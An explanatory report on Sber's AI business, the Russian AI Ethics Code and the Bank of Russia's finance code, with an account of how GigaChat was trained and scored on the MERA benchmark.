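# Sber, GigaChat and Russian corporate AI ethics, 2021–2025

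## Sber, German Gref and the AI Alliance

Sber is the trade name of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and its associated technology companies. The Russian state owns a controlling stake, and German Gref has been chief executive since 2007. In 2019 Sber helped found AI Alliance Russia (the AI Alliance), the industry association that drafted the country's AI Ethics Code (the Code) in 2021. In 2023 Sber released GigaChat, a chatbot to rival ChatGPT. GigaChat runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write.

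The Code is soft law, a set of published norms that organisations adopt voluntarily and that carry no legal penalty. AI Alliance Russia called it a "recommendation document" when announcing it in October 2021. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, did not pass a law on large AI models until July 2026.

Technological sovereignty, a country's ability to build and run key technology without depending on foreign suppliers, is another recurring term in Russian AI policy. Sber has also applied it to individual companies. In a statement on the news site Mid-East.Info, it justified publishing its models' weights (their trained numerical parameters) by saying that any Russian bank or startup could then run the models inside its own closed systems and keep control of its confidential data.

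### Who owns Sber

The bank traces its origins to 1841, when Emperor Nicholas I ordered a network of savings banks across the Russian Empire, according to Altss' investor database entry *Sberbank*. The present company grew out of the Soviet state savings system. Sber says it holds almost a third of all Russian banking assets in its December 2024 press release *Artificial intelligence is destined to become the key resource*, published by Mid-East.Info.

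Russia's central bank was Sber's majority owner until 2020. In April of that year, the government bought the stake, 50% plus one share, with money from its sovereign wealth fund. The two sides had planned to complete the sale in tranches over 18 months, but after the pandemic struck they completed it in one transaction at 189.44 roubles a share, The Moscow Times (2020) reported. The Ministry of Finance acquired half the capital and 52.32% of the votes, according to Nikolova's *Sberbank's controlling stake gets sold to Russian Ministry of Finance*. Russian and foreign investors hold the rest.

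The stake earns the federal budget a good deal of money. For 2024 Sber reported a record profit of 1.58 trillion roubles and paid out 786.9 billion of it in dividends (The Moscow Times, *Sberbank Approves Record $10Bln Dividend Payout*, 2025), in line with the ministry's wish that state companies distribute at least half of their profits. A 2022 sanctions listing of the bank, reproduced by the database OpenSanctions, identifies the finance minister as chairman of its supervisory board. Gref therefore argues about how the state should regulate AI as the head of a company that the state controls and draws income from.

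### From savings bank to technology group

Gref, a former economics minister, set out to turn the bank into a technology company with a banking licence. By November 2019 Sber had built a supercomputer and was planning a "digital ecosystem", according to bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019). That month it also entered the driverless vehicle market through Cognitive Pilot, a joint venture with the software firm Cognitive Technologies, according to RUSSOFT's *Sberbank enters driverless car market, posing a new challenge to Yandex* (2019). In 2020 it dropped "bank" from its logo, and it later added cloud services. Tech Wire Asia's *Russia's biggest bank unveils GigaChat, another rival to ChatGPT* described the chatbot as another step in this transformation.

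Much of this expansion loses money. In the first nine months of 2026, Sber's non-core businesses brought in 419.3 billion roubles and cost almost 536 billion, according to *Сбербанк потратится на ИИ в необъявленных объемах* (2026), a report in the Moscow business daily Kommersant. A year earlier the figures were about 405 billion and 517 billion. Gref told investors in November 2026 that the bank would give up businesses with no prospect of profit in the medium term and continue subsidising only the strategic ones. AI is evidently one of these, since it is the main emphasis of the new corporate plan.

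Two units have done much of the AI work. SberDevices, later renamed SaluteDevices, specialises in speech technology, AI and consumer hardware. *Sberbank*, a member profile from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, a smart-home standards body, lists products including a smart speaker, a smart display, media streamers and a television operating system called Salute TV. The unit released two speakers with built-in GigaChat in August 2024, which www1.ru's *Sber Unveils Two New Smart Speakers with GigaChat AI* (2024) still credited to SberDevices. Sber AI is closer to a research group. Its managing director, Andrei Chertok, listed research and development projects named SberSight, Digital Manager, Graph and TagMe in his lecture slides, *Ключевые тренды в области ИИ*.

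### What Sber spends on AI and says it earns

Gref has given figures for AI spending several times, but they are hard to compare because they use different currencies and cover different periods. In July 2023, at a meeting with President Vladimir Putin, he put the investment at about $1 billion a year and the return at about $3 billion. Interfax's *Investments in Artificial Intelligence provide threefold payback* reports that he also said the bank had been investing "a lot" in the field for 12 or 13 years. His first deputy, Alexander Vedyakhin, had given the return in roubles a month earlier.

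In November 2025, Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025) reported the yearly sums in Sber's three-year, 600-billion-rouble AI investment plan. More than half of the total, 350 billion roubles, was planned for 2026, the last year. A year later, ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф* (2026) reported Gref's new total for the returns, 1.5 trillion roubles over three years.

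| Stated in | Speaker | Money put in | Return that Sber claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Vedyakhin | no figure | 250 billion roubles in 2022; 350 billion expected in 2023 |
| July 2023 | Gref | about $1 billion a year | about $3 billion a year |
| November 2025 | Gref | just over 100 billion roubles in 2024; 150 billion in 2025; 350 billion planned for 2026 | 1.4 trillion roubles for 2024 and 2025 together |
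| November 2026 | Gref | no figure for 2027–2029 | about 1.5 trillion roubles over the last three years |

The returns are Sber's own figures, and Gref gave them without explaining how they were calculated. An income of 1.4 trillion roubles over two years averages 700 billion a year, equal to more than two-fifths of the bank's 2024 profit, though income and profit are different measures.

The spending and the returns cover different ranges of AI, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. Gref said in 2025 that practically all the money he had listed would go on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, while the payoff came from "artificial intelligence as a whole", which includes systems the bank adopted long before GigaChat. He said that year that generative AI alone was not paying for itself, and in November 2026 that it still was not, for Sber or for any other company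 in the world that builds it. He nevertheless called the bank's AI costs as a whole "absolutely" recoverable.

The two most recent totals are also hard to reconcile. If the "last three years" of the 2026 statement are 2024 to 2026, Sber earned only about 100 billion roubles from AI in 2026, after 700 billion a year in the previous two years. If they are 2023 to 2025, the 100 billion belongs to 2023, for which Vedyakhin had expected 350 billion. The 2025 figure, which was partly a forecast, may have proved too high, or the bank may have changed how it counts, but outsiders cannot tell which.

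The AI Alliance's website, AI Alliance Russia, reports that a memorandum signed in November 2025 recognised a first industry methodology for measuring the financial effect of AI. Vedyakhin chairs the Alliance's supervisory board, so this recognition falls short of an outside audit.

Sber has since become less open about its spending. In November 2026 it still planned to spend the 350 billion roubles for that year, according to Haberler's *Sber, 2027-2029 stratejisinde yapay zekaya öncelik vererek öncü rol hedefliyor* (2026). Sber presented its strategy for 2027–2029 the same day, and Коммерсантъ pointed out that it contains no total for AI. Gref said only that the bank would invest in its own data centres and might buy companies in that market.

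### The National AI Strategy and the AI Alliance

Sber's own ethics principles and the Code both cite the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence until 2030 as their foundation. Putin approved the strategy on 10 October 2019 by Decree No. 490. It sets goals for 2024 and 2030 and is meant to make Russia a leading AI power, according to *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of the strategy concerns research, software and hardware, data supply and specialist training.

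The part of the strategy relevant to ethics is its list of basic principles, which CSET (2019) summarises as the protection of human rights, security, transparency, technological sovereignty, integrity of the innovation cycle, cost-effectiveness and support for competition. According to *AI regulation in Russia* (2024), an overview by the Russian security firm Kaspersky, the rules on safety are in point 19. The later ethics rules thus drew on a text that combined human rights with national self-sufficiency.

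The AI Alliance followed within weeks. Gref announced it on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference, with the Ministry of Economic Development in charge on the government side (TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*). The companies signed the agreement the next day, going by the date that the technology news site EWDN gives for Putin's remarks at the signing. It had six founding members:

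- Sber
- Yandex, the search and internet company
- Mail.ru Group, an internet company that later became VK
- MTS, a mobile operator
- Gazprom Neft, an oil company and the only industrial firm among them
- the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign fund

The Alliance began as an agreement without legal personality. It became a registered association in 2020, and its council first met in that form around the start of December, according to Альянс ИИ's *Конкурс для школьников, тренажеры по искусственному интеллекту, программы для вузов* (2020). This is why some accounts give a later founding date than 2019, the year the Alliance itself uses.

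The founders planned to develop AI components together, test new products and train staff, without asking for state money. EWDN reported that they also intended to agree on common principles for using data and to help write new regulation, which made the Alliance a natural author for an ethics code. Industry and government were closely linked from the start. A December 2019 text from the Ministry of Economic Development, translated by CSET, describes an official AI roadmap that would combine the federal AI project with measures by Sber and the Direct Investment Fund.

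Membership has widened beyond technology firms. By February 2024 the Alliance included the property developer Samolet, the fertiliser maker Uralchem, the food producer Rusagro, the petrochemicals group Sibur and the steelmaker Severstal, according to the Moscow technical university Skoltech. T-Bank, a banking competitor of Sber, is also a member, according to Vedyakhin in AI Alliance Russia's *Members of the AI Alliance are laying* (2026). Sber's press release of December 2024 gives a far larger figure of more than 800 Russian companies and says they had all signed the Code. That looks more like a count of the Code's signatories than of the Alliance's members.

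Much of the Alliance's routine work has little to do with ethics. It ranks universities by their AI teaching, keeps a library of successful business uses of AI, and has co-written school textbooks that the education ministry approved for classes from September 2026. An Alliance commission looks after the Code and presented a white paper on AI ethics in December 2024.

### AI Journey

Russian AI policy gets much of its publicity at AI Journey, the conference where the Alliance began. Putin attends every year, according to Коммерсантъ's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026). In December 2024 he sat on the main panel while Gref moderated. ПРАЙМ's *Путин выступил на конференции Сбера по искусственному интеллекту* (2026) lists the economy and digital ministers, a deputy prime minister, the mayor of Moscow and the head of Gazprom Neft among the audience at the 2026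 meeting, held from 26 to 28 November. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan came as a guest.

Sber uses the event both to launch products and to meet with its owner. Gref has made forecasts there, including a 2022 estimate, reported by TASS, that AI could add 1% to Russia's GDP in 2025. Putin has also given instructions there. In November 2023 he announced a new edition of the national strategy and asked the government, the Alliance and the Academy of Sciences to work out how to give Russian scientists access to supercomputers (Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*). A year later Sber announced that GigaChat would process citizens' questions for Putin's televised call-in session. In July 2023 Putin had compared AI's importance to that of the Soviet nuclear and rocket projects (TASS's *Sber annually invests around $1 bln in AI development*).

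### The sanctions of 2022 and the revised strategy

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments cut Sber off from much of its foreign business. The bank came under full blocking sanctions, which freeze assets and forbid dealings with firms in the sanctioning country, and it paid no dividend for 2021, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia plans $4bn in dividends from Sberbank* (2024). Sanctions also block the supply of advanced AI hardware to Russia, and Gref said in May 2026 that Sber hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, according to www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026). The most likely candidate was Huawei's Ascend 950, which ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were already competing for. Separately, OpenAI has kept ChatGPT closed to users in Russia since its launch in November 2022, which left room for a domestic product.

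On 15 February 2024 Putin accordingly signed Decree No. 124, which made around 40 pages of amendments to the national strategy. One amendment, as TASS quoted it, refers to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" in 2022 and 2023 as a source of new challenges. Technological sovereignty had been one of the strategy's principles since 2019, when Sber could still buy Western hardware, but by 2024 it had become a practical problem.

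At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy again, this time to 2036, and argued that AI had reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy that policy had to account for (Коммерсантъ's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026)). He also called for a national action plan. The government already had a draft, according to Парламентская газета's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ* (2026), and its main aim is to get AI into use across the economy with measurable results.

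## The 2021 ethics rules and how they are applied

Sber adopted ethics rules for its own use of AI almost eight months before the Code. Its executive board approved five principles, according to PLUSworld's *Sber developed AI ethics principles* (2021). The bank's press centre had announced them by 2 March 2021, when Banks.am published *Sber becomes one of Russia's first business groups to set AI ethics* (2021). The principles are mandatory for every company in the group.

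### Sber's five principles

The English text in EWDN's *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles* contains these commitments:

- Secure AI: Sber keeps its systems controllable "as much as possible" and does not let them get out of control or harm people.
- Explainable AI: Sber takes responsibility for the AI it uses, strives for maximum transparency and predictability, and protects personal and corporate data.
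- Reliable AI: Sber keeps its systems stable, guarantees human rights and supports only legal uses.
- Responsible AI: Sber focuses on the needs of customers and employees and takes concerns about AI seriously.
- Fair AI: Sber uses AI objectively and on equal terms, and strives for it to benefit humanity.

Most of the rules are very general. The principle of explainable AI, for example, includes no promise to tell customers why a system turned them down.

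A working group within Sber's ESG (environmental, social and governance) committee applies the principles. It takes up disputed ethical questions and monitors how well the principles work and how the public sees them. If someone inside the company asks, it also examines the risks of a particular use of AI with Sber's Risk Committee. Sber did not list a way for customers to bring a case.

Gref said that Sber had studied best practice worldwide and still had no answer to several ethical problems, so the principles would change. He did not consider them perfect, and other companies did not have to use them: "we are not imposing them on anyone outside our group". By October, Sber had helped write a code for the whole country, which is also voluntary.

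### Who drafted the Code

The Code began in December 2020, when Putin called for an internal moral and ethical code for AI and wanted business and the profession to take part, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. The AI Alliance drafted it with the Ministry of Economic Development and the government's Analytical Center, and HSE University in Moscow contributed experts.

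Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that about 500 experts helped develop the code, while AI Alliance Russia's slide presentation *AI Ethics Code* puts the number who discussed it at more than 1,000. The discussions took place in bodies including the Civic Chamber (a state advisory body) and the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament).

The Alliance's six founders signed the Code on 26 October 2021 at a forum in Moscow, together with the state nuclear company Rosatom, the telecoms operator Rostelecom and several universities. AI Alliance Russia noted at the time that the attendees included Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff in the presidential administration. The president had asked for the Code, a ministry helped write it and state-controlled companies were among the first to sign, although the Alliance describes it as self-regulation.

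### The six principles

The full Russian text of the Code has two parts, one on principles and one on how signatories apply them. It addresses "AI actors", a term for everyone involved in creating, supplying, using or regulating AI systems.

| Principle | Main requests to signatories |
|---|---|
| Protecting people's rights and interests is the main priority of AI development | Preserve human autonomy, obey the law, prevent intentional discrimination, assess risks |
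| Those who create and use AI must be aware of their responsibility | Match precautions to the level of risk, prevent harm, protect data |
| Humans are always responsible for the consequences of AI systems | Keep systems under human oversight, do not hand moral choices to them |
| AI should serve its intended purpose and go where it benefits people | Use systems only for their declared tasks |
| The interests of AI development outweigh the interests of competition | Compare systems fairly, warn others of critical vulnerabilities, share data and tools |
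| Information about AI's level, abilities and risks should be as open and truthful as possible | Tell users about a system's uses, harms and limits |

The Code's clauses vary in strength. AI actors "must" obey the law, but the Code only recommends that they assess a system's social risks. The clause on outside assessment is weaker still, calling it "welcome" for critical systems in special cases, provided it does not endanger trade secrets. Yet at the signing, Ruslan Ibragimov, HSE University's director of legal research, said that the Code prescribed an independent assessment of risks.

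Under the Code, signatories should check that their algorithms and data do not lead to intentional discrimination. The Code also recommends tools for detecting bias by race, sex, age, political views, social and economic status and other traits. However, if a company openly declares that its system applies different rules to groups defined by such traits, the Code does not count this as discrimination.

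### Military AI, competition and "strong" AI

The Code's recommendations cover only systems used "exclusively" for civilian purposes. Read literally, this excludes weapons and any system with both civilian and military users. The Code applies only to ethical questions that Russian law and technical regulations do not already settle.

The principle that ranks AI development above competition deals more with industrial policy than with safety. It encourages developers to pool labelled data, make their systems compatible, build national libraries of software and models, and attract Russian private investment. The clause most relevant to safety encourages developers to tell each other about critical vulnerabilities so that these do not spread. The principle includes no request that companies delay a product. It does not rank AI development above people, since the Code makes its human-centred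 approach the "central criterion" for judging conduct.

Clause 2.9 is titled "Control of recursive self-improvement of AI systems", meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself. The first of its two sentences recommends that AI actors cooperate in identifying and checking information about ways to create so-called universal ("strong") AI systems, and in preventing the threats these may pose. The second places the use of "strong" AI technologies under state control.

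The clause mentions self-improvement only in the title, and it doesn't define "strong" AI or name the authority that would control it. It puts the use of such AI under state control but leaves its development to the companies' cooperation. The industry code is still notable for raising the subject in 2021, and the companies that signed it accepted in principle that they should not decide alone how to use such systems.

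### Joining the Code and breaking it

Any AI actor may sign the Code, including foreign ones that operate in Russia or serve people there. An applicant writes to the commission that implements the Code, and the commission adds the applicant to a public register. Each signatory then appoints an AI ethics officer, who is responsible for applying the Code and serves as the contact person. The Code recommends making this appointment within two months of joining.

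Other measures are optional. A signatory may set up an internal ethics commission for disputed questions, help compile a public collection of good and bad practices, or create a voluntary certification scheme.

The Code sets no fine or other penalty for a breach, has no procedure for removing a signatory from the register and does not require signatories to publish a report on compliance. Under the Code, however, others may take a signatory's adherence into account when they grant "support measures" or deal with it in other ways. This could give a company that hopes for state support a reason to sign.

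The commission is the closest thing the Code has to a supervisor, and the AI Alliance runs its secretariat. The commission's chairman is Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank who heads the bank's Center for Human-Centric AI, according to the Code's website, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*. He was already on the commission in its early days, when AI Alliance Russia listed ten members. It now has 23, including lawyers, academics, and managers from Yandex and MTS.

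One of the commission's working groups, which also includes Neznamov, is responsible for assessing whether signatories comply with the Code. The website has a form for reporting unethical uses of AI, with the promise of a reply. A complaint about Sber would therefore go to a body headed by a Sber manager, and the Code has no rule on conflicts of interest.

### How many have signed

At first the Code gained signatories more slowly than its supporters expected. RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021) anticipated that at least 100 Russian AI companies would sign by the end of 2021. The Code had about 30 signatories after that year's AI Journey, and the total passed 100 only in 2022, when Chernyshenko put it at 113 in AI Alliance Russia's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*.

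The biggest jump in signatories came in September 2024. DataGuidance's *Russia* reports that 423 organisations signed at the International Technology Congress, bringing the total to 820, so more than half of all signatories at that point had joined at one event. The other 397 are close to the "more than 400" that the Alliance had reported that summer.

| Date | Signatories in total | Source |
|---|---|---|
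| November 2021 | about 30 | AI Alliance Russia |
| November 2022 | 113 | AI Alliance Russia |
| 2023 | more than 200 | AI Alliance Russia |
| Summer 2024 | more than 400 | AI Alliance Russia |
| September 2024 | 820 | DataGuidance |
| Latest count (undated) | 1,294 | AI Alliance Russia |

More than 50 of the signatories in 2025 were international companies, according to Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025). The totals show how widely the Alliance has promoted the Code, but they are poor evidence of changed behaviour because joining takes little more than a signed application.

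### Later guidance

The commission and the Alliance have since added more specific documents, including declarations on generative AI, the export of AI and general-purpose robots, and guidelines on recommender systems, self-driving vehicles and digital replicas of people. A separate code covers healthcare.

The white paper of December 2024 discusses 42 ethical questions and had more than 90 contributors. Neznamov was editor-in-chief, two of his colleagues at Sber were editors, and the scientific editor came from Yandex, according to the credits in AI Alliance Russia (2025). A newer advisory council on AI ethics includes representatives of Russia's traditional religions. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* lists a rabbi and a scholar from an Orthodox theological academy among the members.

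Some of the guidance narrows the Code. The commission says on its website that telling people they are dealing with AI is desirable but should not be a universal requirement, since in many situations the use of AI may be obvious or disclosure may be unjustified.

### The argument over soft rules

Anna Serebryanikova, president of Russia's Big Data Association, raised the main objection on the day of the signing. She told TASS that a declaration was not enough, and that the Code would hardly change life for the better unless companies and government had processes to put its norms into practice. She spoke from experience, as her field had approved its own code on the ethical use of data in December 2019, and 40 companies had supported it since.

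Serebryanikova thought that regulation should lag behind technology, because ethical norms need judgement and agreement and are hard to turn into rigid rules. She saw self-regulation as an important stage before state regulation.

The Code's supporters made similar arguments. Tatiana Matveeva, an official in the presidential administration, said it should stay open to revision as technology developed. She also expected it to help Russian developers gain acceptance abroad. Ibragimov predicted that its provisions would become part of technical standards and law.

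The need for flexibility is a fair reason for a 2021 document, written before ChatGPT existed, to avoid detailed technical rules. It does not explain the lack of basic checks, such as a duty to publish complaints and their outcomes. That duty would not become outdated with the next generation of models. The ethics officers and working groups partly provide the processes that Serebryanikova wanted, but a register of signatories does not show whether these officers and groups have stopped or changed any product.

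### The Bank of Russia's code for finance

The Bank of Russia also chose soft regulation when it published an AI ethics code for financial firms on 9 July 2025. The code's five principles are human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. Stanislav Korop, then acting director of the bank's financial technology department, said in its *Five principles for using AI* (2025) that soft regulation suited the Russian market best "at the current stage".

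This code is advisory as well, but it is much more concrete about customers. Under the Bank of Russia's full text, financial firms should do the following:

- tell customers that they are using AI, unless this is obvious
- let customers deal with an employee instead
- have an employee review an AI decision if the customer asks
- disregard race, nationality, language, religion and membership of parties or public associations when AI is used in a decision
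- keep employees in control of decisions by AI systems that the firm has rated as high-risk

Firms can also formally join the Bank of Russia's AI ethics code. VTB, another large Russian bank, signed a memorandum to do so in August 2026, according to CNews' *ВТБ присоединился к Кодексу этики ИИ Банка России* (2026). The Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) had already stated that the market followed the recommendations, but it gave no figures. The collection of best practice that the regulator was planning with financial firms for 2026 was still to come.

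### Automated lending as a test

Lending is a good test of these rules because Sber has automated so much of it. In November 2023 Gref said the bank issued about 60% of all loans without human intervention and aimed for 85%, then 100%, according to Interfax's *Sberbank wants to boost share of lending based on AI decisions*. This did not yet apply to complicated products such as project finance.

Three years later, Gref told investors that AI made 99% of decisions in the retail business and would make about 80% of corporate ones by the end of 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Греф назвал решения искусственного интеллекта рациональными и независимыми* (2026). The 99% is a share of retail decisions, so it has a different base from the earlier percentage, which was a share of all loans. Gref expects AI to issue every loan to individuals and 75% of loans to companies "without human participation" from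 early 2027, according to Interfax's *Сбер к 2027 г. будет выдавать 75% кредитов юрлицам и все розничные* (2026).

Gref argues for this on the grounds that AI is independent and makes decisions faster, more accurately and with fewer losses. He expects Sber to be fully autonomous by the end of 2029, but calls this "managed autonomy".

The principle that humans are always responsible does not forbid any of this. Clause 3.2 of the Code requires a human to answer for all consequences of an AI system's work, but specifies in parentheses that the "human" may be a person or a legal entity. Sberbank itself can therefore be the responsible "human", and no employee has to review the application.

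Under clause 3.1 of the Code, signatories should keep AI under human oversight and make it possible for people to cancel socially and legally significant decisions, "where reasonably applicable". A bank could plausibly comply by recording its model's decisions and retaining the power to reverse them. The Code also forbids leaving "responsible moral choice" to AI, but does not explain whether refusing someone a loan is such a choice.

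In a September 2026 lecture, Chernyshenko gave a stricter-sounding version, citing the Code and saying that a human must remain responsible for decisions based on AI's recommendations (RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026)). That describes an employee who takes advice from AI, but AI now makes the decision itself in most of Sber's retail business.

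Suppose Sber's system refuses a loan and the applicant believes the decision was a mistake. The Code gives the applicant no right to an explanation, a review by an employee or compensation. The applicant can write to the commission, but the Code gives the commission no power to overturn the refusal. Sber's own principles are no more useful to the applicant, because the company's working group examines risks at the request of people inside the company.

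The Bank of Russia's code offers borrowers more, since it recommends that an employee review the decision on request. Its provision on explanations is weaker. A bank should explain what a customer has to do for the AI to reach a decision, but may withhold this if it has reasonable grounds to think that disclosure would make the AI less effective. A lender worried about applicants gaming its model could easily invoke this exception.

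The recommendation on high-risk systems could conflict more directly with Sber's plans. If Sber rated its lending model as high-risk, its employees would be expected to control the model's decisions. The regulator's factors for the rating include the number of customers affected, which is very large for Sber's retail loans. But the bank assigns the rating itself, and control may also mean checking decisions afterwards. Since both codes are voluntary, a borrower who wanted to force a review would have to rely on legislation.

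## How GigaChat was trained and what it refuses to discuss

Sber released GigaChat on 24 April 2023, at first only to invited testers. The bank said that it communicated more intelligently in Russian than foreign systems did, as Marrow reported in *Russia's Sberbank releases ChatGPT rival GigaChat*. The main releases since then are:

- Around December 2024: open weights for a model with 20 billion parameters, which Sber published as ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face
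- By March 2025: GigaChat 2, whose larger versions are called Pro and MAX
- November 2025: open weights for GigaChat Ultra Preview and the GigaChat Lightning model, according to Hipolito's *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* (2025)
- 6 July 2026: GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, free to users and developers, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026)
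- 26 November 2026: GigaChat 4 and GigaChat 4 37B, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026)

GigaChat 4 is the current model. Sber describes it as an agent that plans a task, uses software tools, checks the result and corrects its own mistakes, working in the background for several hours if necessary (CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026)). It can take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, or 2,000 to 2,500 pages. Its MIT licence lets anyone run the model, modify it and build it into commercial products, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026).

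### The open model of 2025

The most detailed account of GigaChat's training is *GigaChat Family*, a June 2025 paper by a team under Fedor Minkin at SaluteDevices. It mainly covers the open 20-billion-parameter model. The data behind Sber's proprietary models is not public, and the team acknowledges that outsiders cannot replicate its results.

GigaChat's open model is a mixture of experts. In a dense language model, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides most of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. GigaChat's open model has 64 experts that the router can pick and two more that process every token. Only about 3.3 billion of its 20 billion parameters are active at each step. In the team's experiments, it trained twice as fast as dense models such as the 8-billion-parameter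 version of Meta's Llama 3, and its delay in answering was 40% shorter.

The experts specialise to some extent. When the team recorded the router's choices for different texts, it found distinct patterns for sport, cooking, biology and programming. Boosting the experts associated with sport made the model write about sport. The design draws on work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and how much GigaChat owes to DeepSeek was later disputed.

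The team trained the model on 9.5 trillion tokens. Most came from web pages, and the rest from books, academic articles, program code and synthetic data (text and exercises generated by other models). Good code was scarce, so the team trained on the same 230 billion tokens of code more than five times on average, for a total of 1.3 trillion tokens. The team then used another 1.8 trillion tokens to extend the length of text the model could handle from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000, though its tests showed that much less training would have been enough.

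Almost 64% of the web data used to train GigaChat was in English and only about 26% in Russian, although Sber presents it as a model built for Russian. The clearest adaptation to Russian is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The team compared more than a hundred candidates, and the one with the best overall score averaged 4.18 Russian characters per token, compared with 3.40 for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 2.04 for GPT-4's. Longer tokens let a model read or write the same Russian text in fewer steps.

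Later models are much larger and rely far more on synthetic data. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, Sber's Hugging Face description of a 2026 model, lists 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active at each step. The model's developers used about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, compared with 9 billion distinct ones for the 2025 open model.

### How the team taught it to answer

After the open GigaChat learned to predict text, its developers trained it further on about 250,000 examples of good answers to make it a better assistant. General knowledge made up 34% of this post-training set, science 16%, the use of software functions 16% and text editing 12%.

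Professional "AI trainers" judged whether the answers in the training dialogues followed the instructions, took account of the context, and were factually accurate and safe. They also used TagMe, Sber's data-labelling platform, to choose the best answers from different versions of the model. *GigaChat Family* doesn't define "safe" or list forbidden topics, so it doesn't show whether the trainers marked down answers about politics.

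For version 1.5 of the open model, the team added direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that other researchers had introduced in 2023. The training data consists of questions, each with a good answer and a bad one. A frozen copy of the model serves as a reference. Let G be the probability that the model in training gives the good answer, divided by the reference model's probability of giving it. Let B be the same ratio for the bad answer. For each pair, training then tries to reduce this loss:

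standard loss = −log σ(β log G − β log B)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the bad one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which nobody has checked. The team blamed this focus on the gap for hallucinations (invented facts) and instability.

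Another problem arises when the two answers begin with the same words. Training the model to make the bad answer less likely also makes the shared opening less likely, which can make the good answer less likely too.

The team made two changes. It gave the good and bad answers separate weights, β₁ and β₂, to put more emphasis on improving the good answer than on suppressing the bad one. It also added a term that the text describes as a "normalized negative log-likelihood" relative to the reference model. Such a term grows when the good answer becomes less likely:

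revised loss = −log σ(β₁ log G − β₂ log B) − log G

The formula has a plus sign before the last term, both in the paper and in the version of *GigaChat Family* in the 2025 conference proceedings. A plus sign would reward the model for making the good answer less likely, which is the opposite of the stated purpose. This report uses a minus sign to match the paper's text. The plus is probably a misprint, but only the training code could confirm that.

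The following invented numbers show the difference. Both answers start at 10%, and all the weights are 1.

| | At the start | Both answers become less likely | The good answer becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good answer | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| Probability of the bad answer | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Standard loss | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Revised loss, following the text | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
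| Revised loss, with the printed plus sign | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Under the standard loss, the two outcomes score the same because the good answer is four times as likely as the bad one in both. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22 even when the good answer drops from 10% to 8%. The revised loss clearly favours the outcome in which the good answer becomes more likely. The separate weights contribute to this, since setting β₁ to 2 and β₂ to 1 without the extra term would give a loss of 0.27 when the good answer becomes less likely and 0.19 when it becomes more likely.

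Version 1.5 was a modest improvement on its predecessor. It did better on two programming tests and on following instructions, but its score on a mathematics test fell from 0.462 to 0.393. Its overall score on the main Russian benchmark was almost unchanged, falling from 0.512 to 0.511.

### Test scores

That benchmark is MERA, a collection of tests created for Russian. The following scores come from *GigaChat Family* and date from 2025, so newer models have replaced all those listed.

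| | MERA total | Harmlessness test |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.682 | 0.931 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.677 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.675 | 0.931 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.670 | 0.948 |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 | 0.862 |
| GigaChat open model, version 1.5 | 0.511 | 0.793 |

In Russian, GigaChat 2 MAX performed close to the leading foreign models of the time. It beat all of them on questions from Russia's school-leaving exam, scoring 0.581 to Claude's 0.536, but did worse than Claude at working out what a pronoun refers to.

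The harmlessness score is limited evidence of safety because the test measures how well a model can identify harmless behaviour, and a model that does this well may still behave badly. Mixtral-8x22B, a French model with a MERA total of only 0.486, scored 0.966. The test also appears to be small. All the published harmlessness scores are consistent with a set of 58 questions, in which case GigaChat 2 MAX would have got three wrong and Claude four.

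Some of the people who built the MERA benchmark also helped develop GigaChat, one of the models tested on it. Alena Fenogenova, first author on the MERA paper, coordinated the research for *GigaChat Family* and worked on its evaluation. Nikita Savushkin contributed to both, and the GigaChat team thanks Sergey Markov, another MERA author, for his feedback. This overlap is not evidence that anyone trained GigaChat on the test questions.

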